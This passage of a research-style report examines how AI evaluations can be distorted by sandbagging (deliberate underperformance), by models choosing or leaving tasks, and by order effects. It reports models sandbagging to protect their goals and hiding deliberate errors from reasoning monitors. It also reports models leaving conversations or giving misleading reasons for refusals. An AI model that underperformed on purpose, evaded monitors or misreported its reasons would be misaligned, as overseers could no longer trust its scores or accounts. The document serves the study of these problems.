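Since the model attempts every task, coverage is 100 per cent and the formula for the selection effect, (1 − c)(p − q), gives zero. The score may still be far below the model's capability. Let f be the success rate the model would have if it tried throughout, and h the share of all tasks that it fails on purpose. The evaluator sees only

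y = f − h.

Model A's score of 70 per cent, for instance, could reflect an ability of 85 per cent with 15 points deliberately withheld. As with Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, the model might have been able to do any task it failed, so the worst-case interval for f runs from y to 100 per cent. *Propensities Please* (2026), which tests models for several kinds of misbehaviour, notes that sandbagging is harder to detect because it means underperforming relative to a capability that the evaluator may not know.

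### Three causes of the same low score

A model may underperform as a strategy of its own, for instance because it has read that a high score will lead its developer to retrain it. A developer may also have trained or instructed it to underperform. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, call these model-initiated and developer-induced sandbagging. The third cause is weak elicitation, in which the evaluator unintentionally lowers the model's score by using a poor prompt or leaving out a tool.

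A developer can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes two ways this might happen. Training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge may only teach it not to show that knowledge. Training against refusals may stop a model from refusing openly but leave it underperforming without saying so, which is a reason for caution with helpful-only variants. Anthropic caused hidden underperformance deliberately when it briefly placed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, although it was restricting a product and had disclosed the policy.

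Measuring what a model can do requires undoing all three causes of underperformance, and it hardly matters which one was responsible. Judging whether the model is trustworthy depends mostly on the first. Most experiments study the second as a stand-in for the first, because a researcher who created the underperformance knows how large it is.

### From instructed to strategic underperformance

Much of this research builds on a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues. Cacioli (2026) reports in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* that the study showed leading models of the time could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their general performance, and that a model or its handlers could shape its scores at will. Van der Weij and colleagues also suggested checking how accuracy changes with difficulty. A weak model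 should solve easy questions and fail hard ones, while a strong model that chooses its failures carelessly will miss some easy ones too.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a similar experiment from 2025. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and then prompted the model to hit particular accuracies. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these prompts. This is unsurprising, since a model needs a fair idea of which answers are right to hit a target, but it means the problem grows with the abilities evaluators most want to measure.

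In these studies, people asked the models to perform poorly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has looked for cases where a model has a reason to underperform but nobody asks it to. Its *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, tested in April 2025, sandbagged when this helped them achieve their goals, as did a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, and the goals in its system prompt strongly influenced its behaviour. By March 2026, Apollo Research was reporting low rates of sandbagging for GPT-5.4.

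These results show that models can decide to underperform without being told to, but not how often they do so in an ordinary benchmark run, where nobody has given the model a goal that a high score would obstruct. The later low rates of sandbagging are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested for sandbagging. Apollo found strong evaluation awareness in the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, and in May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed.

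### Reading the model's reasoning

If models wrote down their intention to fail, evaluators could find sandbagging by reading the reasoning before each answer. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary, describes Anthropic as taking a weaker position, that a model that sandbags might not mention it every time but probably would at some point. The commentary expresses doubt that this will remain true.

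A model's stated intention to underperform can also be misleading. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models that wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag a programming task still produced correct code. An evaluator who relied on the reasoning alone would have recorded sandbagging that had no effect on the score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the strongest evidence so far that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect sandbagging. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A second model read the reasoning behind the answers that changed from right to wrong, looking for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's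 deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On an internal software engineering test, it caught none of Astra's.

Merely telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored made little difference in this experiment, so the result only shows what Astra can do when asked. OpenAI still concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly if it tried. The newsletter Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra already sandbags on safety-related tasks it dislikes, but the system card reports no confirmed case.

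### The below-chance test

Clinical neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. They might show a set of pictures to a patient who claims memory loss, then ask which picture in each of 100 pairs was in the set. A patient who remembers nothing will get about 50 right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right has probably recognised many of the pictures and deliberately picked the other one in the pair. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the same logic to test language models for sandbagging.

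On 100 two-choice questions, the probability that a guesser gets 35 or fewer right is

P(X ≤ 35) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 35)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. A score that low therefore suggests that the model knew many of the right answers and avoided them. An evaluator who runs 500 such tests should still expect about one guesser to score that low by luck, and needs a stricter cut-off.

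The calculation assumes that a model without the knowledge is as likely to be right as wrong. The assumption fails if the questions have tempting wrong answers, because an honest but misinformed model can then score below chance. It also fails if the right answer is too often in the same position. If the first option is right in only 35 of 100 questions, a model that always picks it scores 35. Randomising the order of the options removes that problem.

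A more serious limitation is how much a model can hide without falling below chance. Suppose it knows the answers to a share K of the questions, deliberately misses a share w of those, and guesses on the rest. With m options per question, its expected score is

K(1 − w) + (1 − K)/m,

which is below the chance rate of 1/m only if w > 1 − 1/m. The model has to throw away more than half of what it knows on two-choice questions, and more than nine tenths on ten-choice questions. A model that knows 80 per cent of the answers to a two-choice test would honestly score 90. If it misses 40 per cent of the questions it knows, it scores 58 and passes the below-chance test comfortably. Astra's drop on WMDP, where each question has four options, corresponds to missing only about a fifth of what it knew.

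A below-chance score is therefore good evidence of avoidance, but a score at or above chance does almost nothing to rule it out. Cacioli notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

### Small models that favoured answer positions

Cacioli published two studies of this test in April 2026. The first tested three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Cacioli prompted them to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. No model scored significantly below the 10 per cent chance rate in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6 per cent, for Llama on law.

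Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to do badly. They gave the same answer as under an honest prompt on 61 to 89 per cent of questions, depending on the subject. Llama did change its behaviour, but it seems to have chosen options by their letter more than by whether they were wrong. It picked E for 32 per cent of the questions and F for 26 per cent, although its answers under the honest prompt had been spread almost evenly across the options. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

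Cacioli also asked the models for the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4 per cent and Phi's to 3 per cent, so both could identify right answers and avoid them, but they didn't do this when told to "deliberately underperform". Llama stayed above chance even with the more precise instruction.

The first study kept the options in a fixed order, so something about the questions themselves might have led Llama to choose E and F. In the follow-up, Cacioli ran 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and again with them rotated, so every option moved to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51.2 per cent of the questions before the rotation and 49.9 per cent after it. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1 per cent of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A.

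The preference held in the totals but was less consistent on individual questions. Llama kept the same letter after rotation on only 37.3 per cent of them, below the 50 per cent threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that the model followed position.

A model that answers by position will score near chance on those questions, because the letters are unrelated to the correct answers. Anyone relying on the below-chance test would then mistake its sandbagging for ignorance. Counting how often the model picks each letter works better here. On a scale where 1 means that a model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 means that it uses only one, Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.68. This check takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals. However, it has worked on only one model, under a blunt instruction, and nobody knows how often other stressful prompts would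 cause a false alarm. Cacioli expects it to be less useful against more sophisticated models, which could choose wrong answers by their content.

### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging with current methods. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to identify which were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

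Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team had "password-locked" them, training them to do badly unless the input contained a particular trigger. The trigger let the red team verify that the ability was still there. Without it, both models imitated a real, weaker model. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three models did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third, Yew, was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

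In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
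| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. It wrote that Cedar, the sandbagger it had missed, was the only model fit for release. In the second phase, it caught Cedar but missed the other sandbagger and wrongly flagged two models. The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The team's extreme percentages may exaggerate its confidence, because to win it had to give a sandbagger at least 90 per cent.

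Behavioural methods did worst. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab as suspicious for scoring almost exactly 50 per cent on a science test. The blue team distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, a habit of the small model it was copied from. Changing the prompt worked no better, since Cedar gained less from it than some honest models did. In an easier trial game, where the honest models had no odd habits and the sandbaggers were cruder, the blue team had caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. These methods can catch clumsy sandbagging, but they failed against good imitation of a weaker model.

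The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones by reading a model's internal activity. It correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered it, and it failed the blue team's own checks on Oak. The team couldn't establish what the probe was responding to, so they gave it little weight, which was a mistake in Cedar's case.

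Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates, as Taylor and colleagues say. The red team could also train the underperformance in directly, leaving no reasoning about it to read. A model acting alone may not be able to do this. The game most resembles a case where a developer wants to deceive an outside tester.

### Recovering hidden ability by training

The blue team exposed Cedar by training it repeatedly, for each test, on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its trigger, and they rose most on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges, but an analysis after the game found that Oak's score would have risen by about 35 points.

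One example can have this effect because it doesn't have to teach the subject. A worked answer to one physics problem contains very little physics. If accuracy jumps on all the other problems, the model must already have had most of the knowledge, and the training changed only whether the model used it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define a hidden ability as one that a similar prompt or a small change to the model's parameters would bring out.

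For the same reason, a gain doesn't prove sandbagging. An example can correct weak elicitation of an honest model by showing it the expected format, a better way to set out its reasoning or how to use the tools. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and a small model that the blue team knew to be honest gained 10 on a reasoning test. Training can also teach the task itself. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one example, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

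Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain may not show by how much. Oak's trigger raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so more than half of the 35-point gain came from something other than removing the lock. Noise can also inflate a gain. The blue team kept the training stage with the best test score, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five scores varied independently with a standard error of 5 points, the highest would average about 6 points above the true rate.

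The training example has to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, the only ability it was hiding. Training the models to stop refusing didn't help either model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance mostly declined.

Niyigaba and colleagues recovered some hidden ability without training the models. They compared the internal activity of four models under honest and sandbagging prompts to find the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) whose connections to related heads had weakened most. Switching off some of these heads restored part of the lost accuracy on MMLU, and worked better than switching off random heads. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points. But the method needs a condition in which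 the model is known to be honest, and an evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging may not have one.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the kind of task being tested to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting to detect it. This is sensible for estimating capability, because the false alarms that ruined detection do no harm when the aim is to get the highest score. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with their own reasons to underperform. A model might also resist reinforcement learning, which rewards its own successful attempts. Some models that Jang and colleagues built to resist it did so, so a score that stays low after reinforcement learning isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the ability. Training those models on worked examples quickly recovered the abilities they were hiding.

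### What a low score can support

A model can fail tasks it is able to do, but it can't solve tasks beyond its ability except through lucky guesses or leaked answers. A score is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. If the model may not be cooperating, a low score is evidence that it can do at least this well, but concluding that it can do no better requires separate evidence that it was trying.

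GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI then allowed for refusals by counting them as successes, which raised the score to 45.4 per cent, still below the 54 per cent it uses as a mark of expert performance. No similar correction exists for sandbagging, because deliberate failures are not labelled, and counting every failure as a success would give any model 100 per cent.

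Astra could have hidden a score above the expert mark by deliberately failing ten of the 108 questions, which would have lowered its score by about 9 points. It scored 16 points lower on WMDP when told to underperform. Nothing suggests that it held back on the biology test, and OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards anyway because Astra had scored above the thresholds on three other tests. But if a release decision had rested on this test alone, the 45 per cent score would have supported it only to the extent that OpenAI had reason to believe Astra was trying.

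Training the model on correct answers to similar questions could help show whether its low score reflects inability. If the score stayed near 45, inability would become the more likely explanation. If it rose past 54, the developer should plan for the higher score, whatever caused the increase. Open-ended work such as research may have no correct answers to train on, so a low score on it from a model with a reason to underperform is weak support for relaxing any safeguard.

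## Models that choose among tasks or leave them

When an evaluator or a product lets a model choose its tasks, the model can avoid some of them openly instead of hiding its choice by failing on purpose. Its score then depends on its preferences as well as its ability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) measured such preferences in 20 language models from ten providers. The paper uses "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

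Most earlier studies asked models what they would like without making them act on the answer. Wang and colleagues had each model write A or B on the first line of its reply and then start the chosen task. Their software cut off the longest tasks after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose. The method still partly resembled a survey, because two of the three experiments asked outright which option the model would prefer. It is also unclear whether a model considers the work ahead when it writes that first letter.

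### Putting preferences on a scale

To turn thousands of choices into a ranking, Wang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each task i a strength βᵢ. When the model sees task i first and task j second, the probability that it picks i is

P(i chosen) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + α),

where σ is the same curve as in the item response formulas. The term α measures the pull of the order itself. If it is positive, the model tends to pick whichever task comes first. The researchers randomised the order and estimated α along with the strengths. They then converted the strengths to Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. With the order effect removed, a task that leads another by D points has a probability of

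1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of being the one chosen. A lead of 200 points means a choice rate of 76 per cent, and a lead of 600 points means 97 per cent.

Order effects can be larger than preferences. For Llama 3.3 70B, the order effect α was 964 points on one set of tasks. If this model preferred one task to another by 600 points, it would almost always choose the preferred task when it came first, but only 11 per cent of the time when it came second. If the order were random, it would choose that task about 55 per cent of the time, so a strong preference would look like near indifference. Models that could reason before answering had much smaller order effects on average.

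### What the models chose

In the first experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A model might pick the short version just to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that needed similar amounts of output. The models usually picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The trend was clear among the nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83), but less certain among the nine that do not (0.58, p = 0.10).

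The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 artificial "leisure" questions. For the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about anything, then had a language model write a question that each text might have answered. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 models disliked giving recommendations and making ethical judgments. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically more than 600 points. Part of the preference for leisure questions may come from their style, since a language model wrote them and people wrote the rest, although the researchers told the model to imitate casual human questions.

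Wang and colleagues used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate the effect of individual features while holding the others constant. The last column below converts each effect into the rate at which models would choose a question over an otherwise similar one with the lowest level of that feature.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Implied choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
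| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the third effect covert sycophancy, because the models avoided giving unwelcome answers where older models might have flattered the user. One weakness is that each model labelled the questions itself, and the models disagreed moderately about the labels, but the overall pattern was the same when the researchers used each question's most common label.

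In the third experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. They tended to favour professional, scientific and technical services and to avoid real estate, retail and finance. The models agreed less about these tasks than about the questions, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for industry sectors, compared with 0.79 for question categories.

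More capable models had firmer preferences. On the Quora questions, their choice probabilities were further from 50 per cent, and they were less likely to choose in circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. On the occupational tasks, more capable models also had stronger preferences, but the decline in circular choices was no longer statistically clear after the researchers excluded models with large order effects. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is only a reasonable guess that the trend continues in today's leading models.

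The models differed more when they did not have to choose from a menu. In sessions of "free time" with a command line and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to produce mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. An evaluator who graded the results would be comparing different activities.

### How a preference changes a score

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of technical tasks and 50 per cent of real-estate tasks, and each round of a test offers one of each. If the evaluator assigns the two types equally often, the expected score is

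0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

If the model chooses freely and prefers technical tasks by 600 points, the expected score is

0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.79.

If it prefers real-estate tasks by the same margin, the expected score is

0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.51.

Two models with identical abilities could therefore score 28 points apart. Write w for the share of chosen tasks that are technical, and s₁ and s₂ for the success rates on technical and real-estate tasks. Free choice then changes the score by

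(w − ½)(s₁ − s₂).

The change is zero if the model picks both types equally often or does equally well on both. It is another form of the selection effect described earlier. The model attempts half of the tasks, so coverage is 0.5, and 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.51) gives the same 14 points.

Like human examinees who choose their questions, a model may pick tasks that lower its score. *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of preferences over 3,600 artificial tasks. Mythos Preview favored difficult tasks more than any other model compared. If it also fails those tasks most often, a test that let it choose would understate its ability.

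Firmer preferences can also raise a model's score without any gain in ability. If an older model picks the technical task 60 per cent of the time and its successor picks it 97 per cent of the time, the score rises from 0.68 to 0.79 even if their abilities are the same. As with declined tasks, the errors partly cancel out when the models being compared have similar preferences and similar gaps in ability. Going by Wang and colleagues' results, that is more likely for question categories than for occupations.

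An evaluator needs the model's actual choices, rather than the corrected Elo points, to calculate the effect on a score. Llama 3.3 70B has such a large order effect that, despite a 600-point preference, it would choose the two types of task almost equally often if their order were randomised. It would then score about 0.67, close to the 0.65 for an even mix. If the technical task always came first, it would choose that task nearly every time and score 0.80.

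Letting a model choose the length of a task can have a similar effect. Suppose a model gets each item in a list right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and the evaluator passes only perfect lists. The model would pass on 45 per cent of 80-item lists but only 20 per cent of 160-item lists. A model that picked the shorter list whenever the work was tedious would therefore look more than twice as reliable as one that picked the longer list. If a model averse to unwelcome truths chose its own questions, it would tend to leave out those on which honesty is hardest, which could distort a test of honesty.

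An evaluator who logs every choice can bring the expected score back to 0.65 by weighting the two types equally. But if the model chooses its preferred type 97 per cent of the time, 100 rounds will include only about three attempts at the disliked type, far too few to estimate a success rate.

### Whether models do worse work on what they dislike

The calculation above assumes that 0.8 and 0.5 measure ability. If a model also puts less effort into tasks it dislikes, its scores would understate its ability even if it had to attempt every task. Wang and colleagues did not grade the finished work, so their study can't show whether this happens.

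In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) first measured five unnamed frontier models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. Pairwise choices and direct ranking gave very similar orders. They then gave the models yes-or-no reading questions from the BoolQ benchmark and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. The questions stayed the same while the recipient changed, so question difficulty could not explain any difference in accuracy.

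Two of the five models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, and two showed no significant relationship. The fifth tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, but this was significant by the study's threshold on only one of the two sets of questions. Even where preference helped, the effect was tiny. One model's accuracy ranged from 88.9 per cent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

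Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on two agent benchmarks, GAIA and Cybench. But they used only 53 GAIA tasks and 16 Cybench tasks, and they say the test could have missed small effects. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which makes deliberate underperformance less likely to appear.

Preferences affected refusals more consistently, at least when the models had to recommend one of two recipients for a donation. All five models refused more often when they liked the recipients less. On BoolQ, one model refused more for recipients it disliked, one refused more for recipients it liked, one showed no clear pattern and two never refused. Models sometimes said they were refusing because answering would be cheating, when the pattern of refusals suggested that the recipient was the reason. An evaluator who sorted refusals by stated reason could therefore miss a preference.

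These experiments varied who would benefit from the work, not the work itself, so they don't show whether a model does worse on tedious tasks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks directly, using 1,305 small tasks and five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model rated its motivation for a task from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the researchers told each model to choose one of two tasks and carry it out, but stopped the output once the model had chosen. In a third set of sessions, each model received one task at a time, and a language model graded the result.

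The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Their ratings also correlated modestly with performance, at 0.33 when given before the task and 0.41 when given after it. The later figure is harder to interpret because the model had its own answer in front of it. Neither figure shows that low motivation causes poor work. A model may simply give low ratings to tasks it does badly, since the tasks included some that a language model can't do, such as counting to a billion, and motivation ratings rose with the models' ratings of their own mastery.

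A stronger test changes the motivation and keeps the task the same. Nahum and colleagues added short prefixes to the tasks. Prefixes that called the work futile or meaningless reduced effort and quality in every model they tested, though the futility prefix said there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction not to try. Prefixes that offered money or encouragement raised the models' reported motivation but did not reliably improve their work. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives and found no reliable improvement in performance.

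So far, the choice of tasks seems to cause much more error than reduced effort. A strong preference could move the score in the example by 14 points, while accuracy on BoolQ changed by less than 1 point. The comparison is rough because the 14 points come from invented success rates, and the BoolQ experiment varied who would benefit from the work, not the model's preference for the task.

### Leaving partway through

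Some models can also end a conversation partway through. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compared three ways of offering this option.

| Method | How the model leaves | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | It calls a tool described in its instructions | Cheap, with few false exits | The model may forget the tool in a long conversation |
| String | It writes a set phrase | Cheap, and works without tools | The phrase can end up in the user's text |
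| Prompt | A temporary message after each reply asks whether it wants to leave | Leaves the original instructions unchanged | Costly, with order effects and false exits |

Ensign and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations and had three open models reply to each user message. Depending on the model and method, the models chose to leave in 0.28 to 32 per cent of conversations. These figures are probably too high. The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model, and a separate experiment suggested that this could inflate exit rates up to fourfold. With the prompt method, about 22 per cent of one model's exits were also mistakes. For example, when a user had been asking for translations, the model might treat the question about leaving as more text to translate. After allowing for both problems, the researchers estimate a range of 0.06 to 7 per cent.

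The order of the options mattered here too. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59 per cent of a set of harmless conversations when the prompt mentioned leaving first and 11 per cent when it mentioned staying first. That was an extreme case, but in another model the order effect changed direction between groups of questions. A single α can't correct for such a reversal, so some order bias may remain in Wang and colleagues' Elo scores.

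The models left conversations for many reasons, including harmful requests and abuse but also disgusting topics, role-play, emotional intensity and users repeating a request. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. The stated reason was that it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information. In a test of whether a model can recover from errors, such exits would remove the cases the test was meant to measure.

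Suppose a test has 100 sessions, each with an easy first step and a hard second step. The model would pass 90 of the first steps and 50 of the second, for a forced-attempt score of 140/200, or 70 per cent. Now suppose it leaves 40 sessions after the first step, and would have passed only 8 of the 40 second steps it skipped. It passes 42 of the other 60, so its accuracy on attempted steps is

(90 + 42)/160 = 82.5 per cent.

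Five points of the increase come from skipping second steps, which are harder on average. The other 7.5 points come from leaving the sessions where the second step would have gone worst. A test of conduct can lose evidence in the same way. If a model leaves whenever a user becomes abusive, the evaluator doesn't learn how the model would treat that user ten messages later.

Checking for refusals won't catch all of these exits. In up to 13 per cent of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, models left without refusing anything. Jailbreaks reduced refusals but tended to increase exits in the two models tested. Removing Qwen3-8B's tendency to refuse also raised its rate of exits without refusal, from 3 per cent to as much as 31 per cent, but only with some methods. An evaluator who suppresses refusals to improve coverage should therefore remove any exit as well, or at least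 count how often the model uses it.

The exits in these experiments did nothing, and the prompts told the models so. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes acted as if the exit worked, and in one case it called the exit tool 13 times before writing the story the user had asked for. The exit rates may therefore poorly predict how often models would use an exit that worked.

### Welfare reasons for an exit

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end some conversations. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the company explains that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but wants to take easy precautions in case their welfare matters. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and apparent distress when users persisted with them. It also tended to end such conversations when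 it could.

The company restricted the feature to its consumer chat products. Claude may use it only as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect the conversation, or when the user asks it to. It must not leave when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat immediately. With these limits, the exit should have little effect on ordinary benchmarks, most of which don't run through the consumer products.

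Extending such an exit to Claude Code could affect measurement more. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the welfare assessment in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model repeatedly raised the lack of one there as a concern during long interviews. Many agent benchmarks set the kind of long coding task that people use Claude Code for, so an exit could remove some of those tasks from the results.

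Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, give further reasons for giving models an exit. If models do have interests, an exit would extend to them something like the human norm of consent. It could also reveal preferences that developers never intended to train. They speculate that a model stuck in a situation at odds with its preferences is more likely to behave badly, so an exit would be useful for safety even if the model has no welfare. They also list risks, including interrupted work and the possibility that mentioning an exit leads a model to expect an unpleasant conversation.

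These arguments are strongest if a model's choices reveal its interests, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do. Whether a model leaves depends on the wording, the order of the options and the method. Ensign and colleagues reply that human preferences also change with the wording of a question and still matter. That is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't address the false exits, where the model had misread the question.

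Preferences also depend on the character a model is playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to predict task choices from the internal activity of two open models. They report that the pattern the classifier found helps control the choices as well as predict them, which is some evidence that the choices reflect an evaluation inside the model. But the preferences shifted when the model took on an evil persona, so it is unclear whose interests a choice would express.

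Training can also change preferences. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the people who use AI, then gave them an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' forced-choice test. The original model clearly preferred tasks that helped the user over tasks that helped a third party, scoring 1.57 on the study's scale. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users scored 0.15. Even ordinary updates can change what a model prefers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 did. A developer could therefore train away the signs of an unmet interest without meeting it. A preference that comes from training may still matter, since upbringing shapes human preferences too.

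Asking the model directly doesn't resolve the doubt. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare assessment, Mowshowitz reports that the model estimated a 41 per cent chance that it deserves moral consideration. After seeing the draft system card and internal documents, it lowered its estimate to between 15 and 35 per cent. Mowshowitz calls this "stacking the deck".

Anthropic's case for letting models leave doesn't depend on answering these questions, because the precaution does little harm in a consumer chat. In a test, however, every exit loses data, whether the model had an interest in leaving or picked that option because it came first.

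## Test designs that separate ability from choice

To find out how a model would have done on the tasks it skipped, an evaluator needs to make some tasks mandatory. Psychologists who study animal memory have used mandatory tests this way since the 1990s. They can't ask a monkey whether it remembers something, so they compare its performance on tests it chooses to take with its performance on tests it has to take.

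### Tests a monkey could not decline

Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes a 2001 experiment of this kind with two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture on a touch screen, and the test after a delay was to pick that picture out of four. Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, in *Information Seeking in Animals*, describe the payoffs. A right answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could decline the test before seeing it and get an ordinary food pellet, which it liked less than a peanut. On the other third, it had to take the test.

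The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose. Roberts and colleagues explain that forced tests average over good and poor memories, while chosen tests should include only memories the monkey judged to be good. In the notation used earlier, accuracy on forced tests estimates f, accuracy on chosen tests estimates p, and the gap between them is the selection effect. As the delay rose from 12.5 to 200 seconds, the monkeys forgot more and declined more tests, and the gap widened.

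The widening gap helps to rule out the possibility that the monkeys did worse on forced tests because they disliked having no choice. That dislike should have lowered their accuracy at short delays too, where the gap was smaller. Hampton also included trials with no picture to remember, where the monkeys could only guess, and they declined the great majority of those tests. An evaluator could similarly include a few questions about invented people to check that a model's choices depend on its ability.

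Later studies support the result. Templer (2009), in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, hid food under one of four cups and found that six monkeys were more accurate when they could decline the test. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, argue that a simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. Declining always earns a reward, so a monkey might have a weak, constant tendency to decline, which a strong memory overrides. This objection matters for whether monkeys know what they remember, but it doesn't affect the measurement, because forced trials show how accurate the animal is without a choice, whatever mechanism makes the choice on the other trials.

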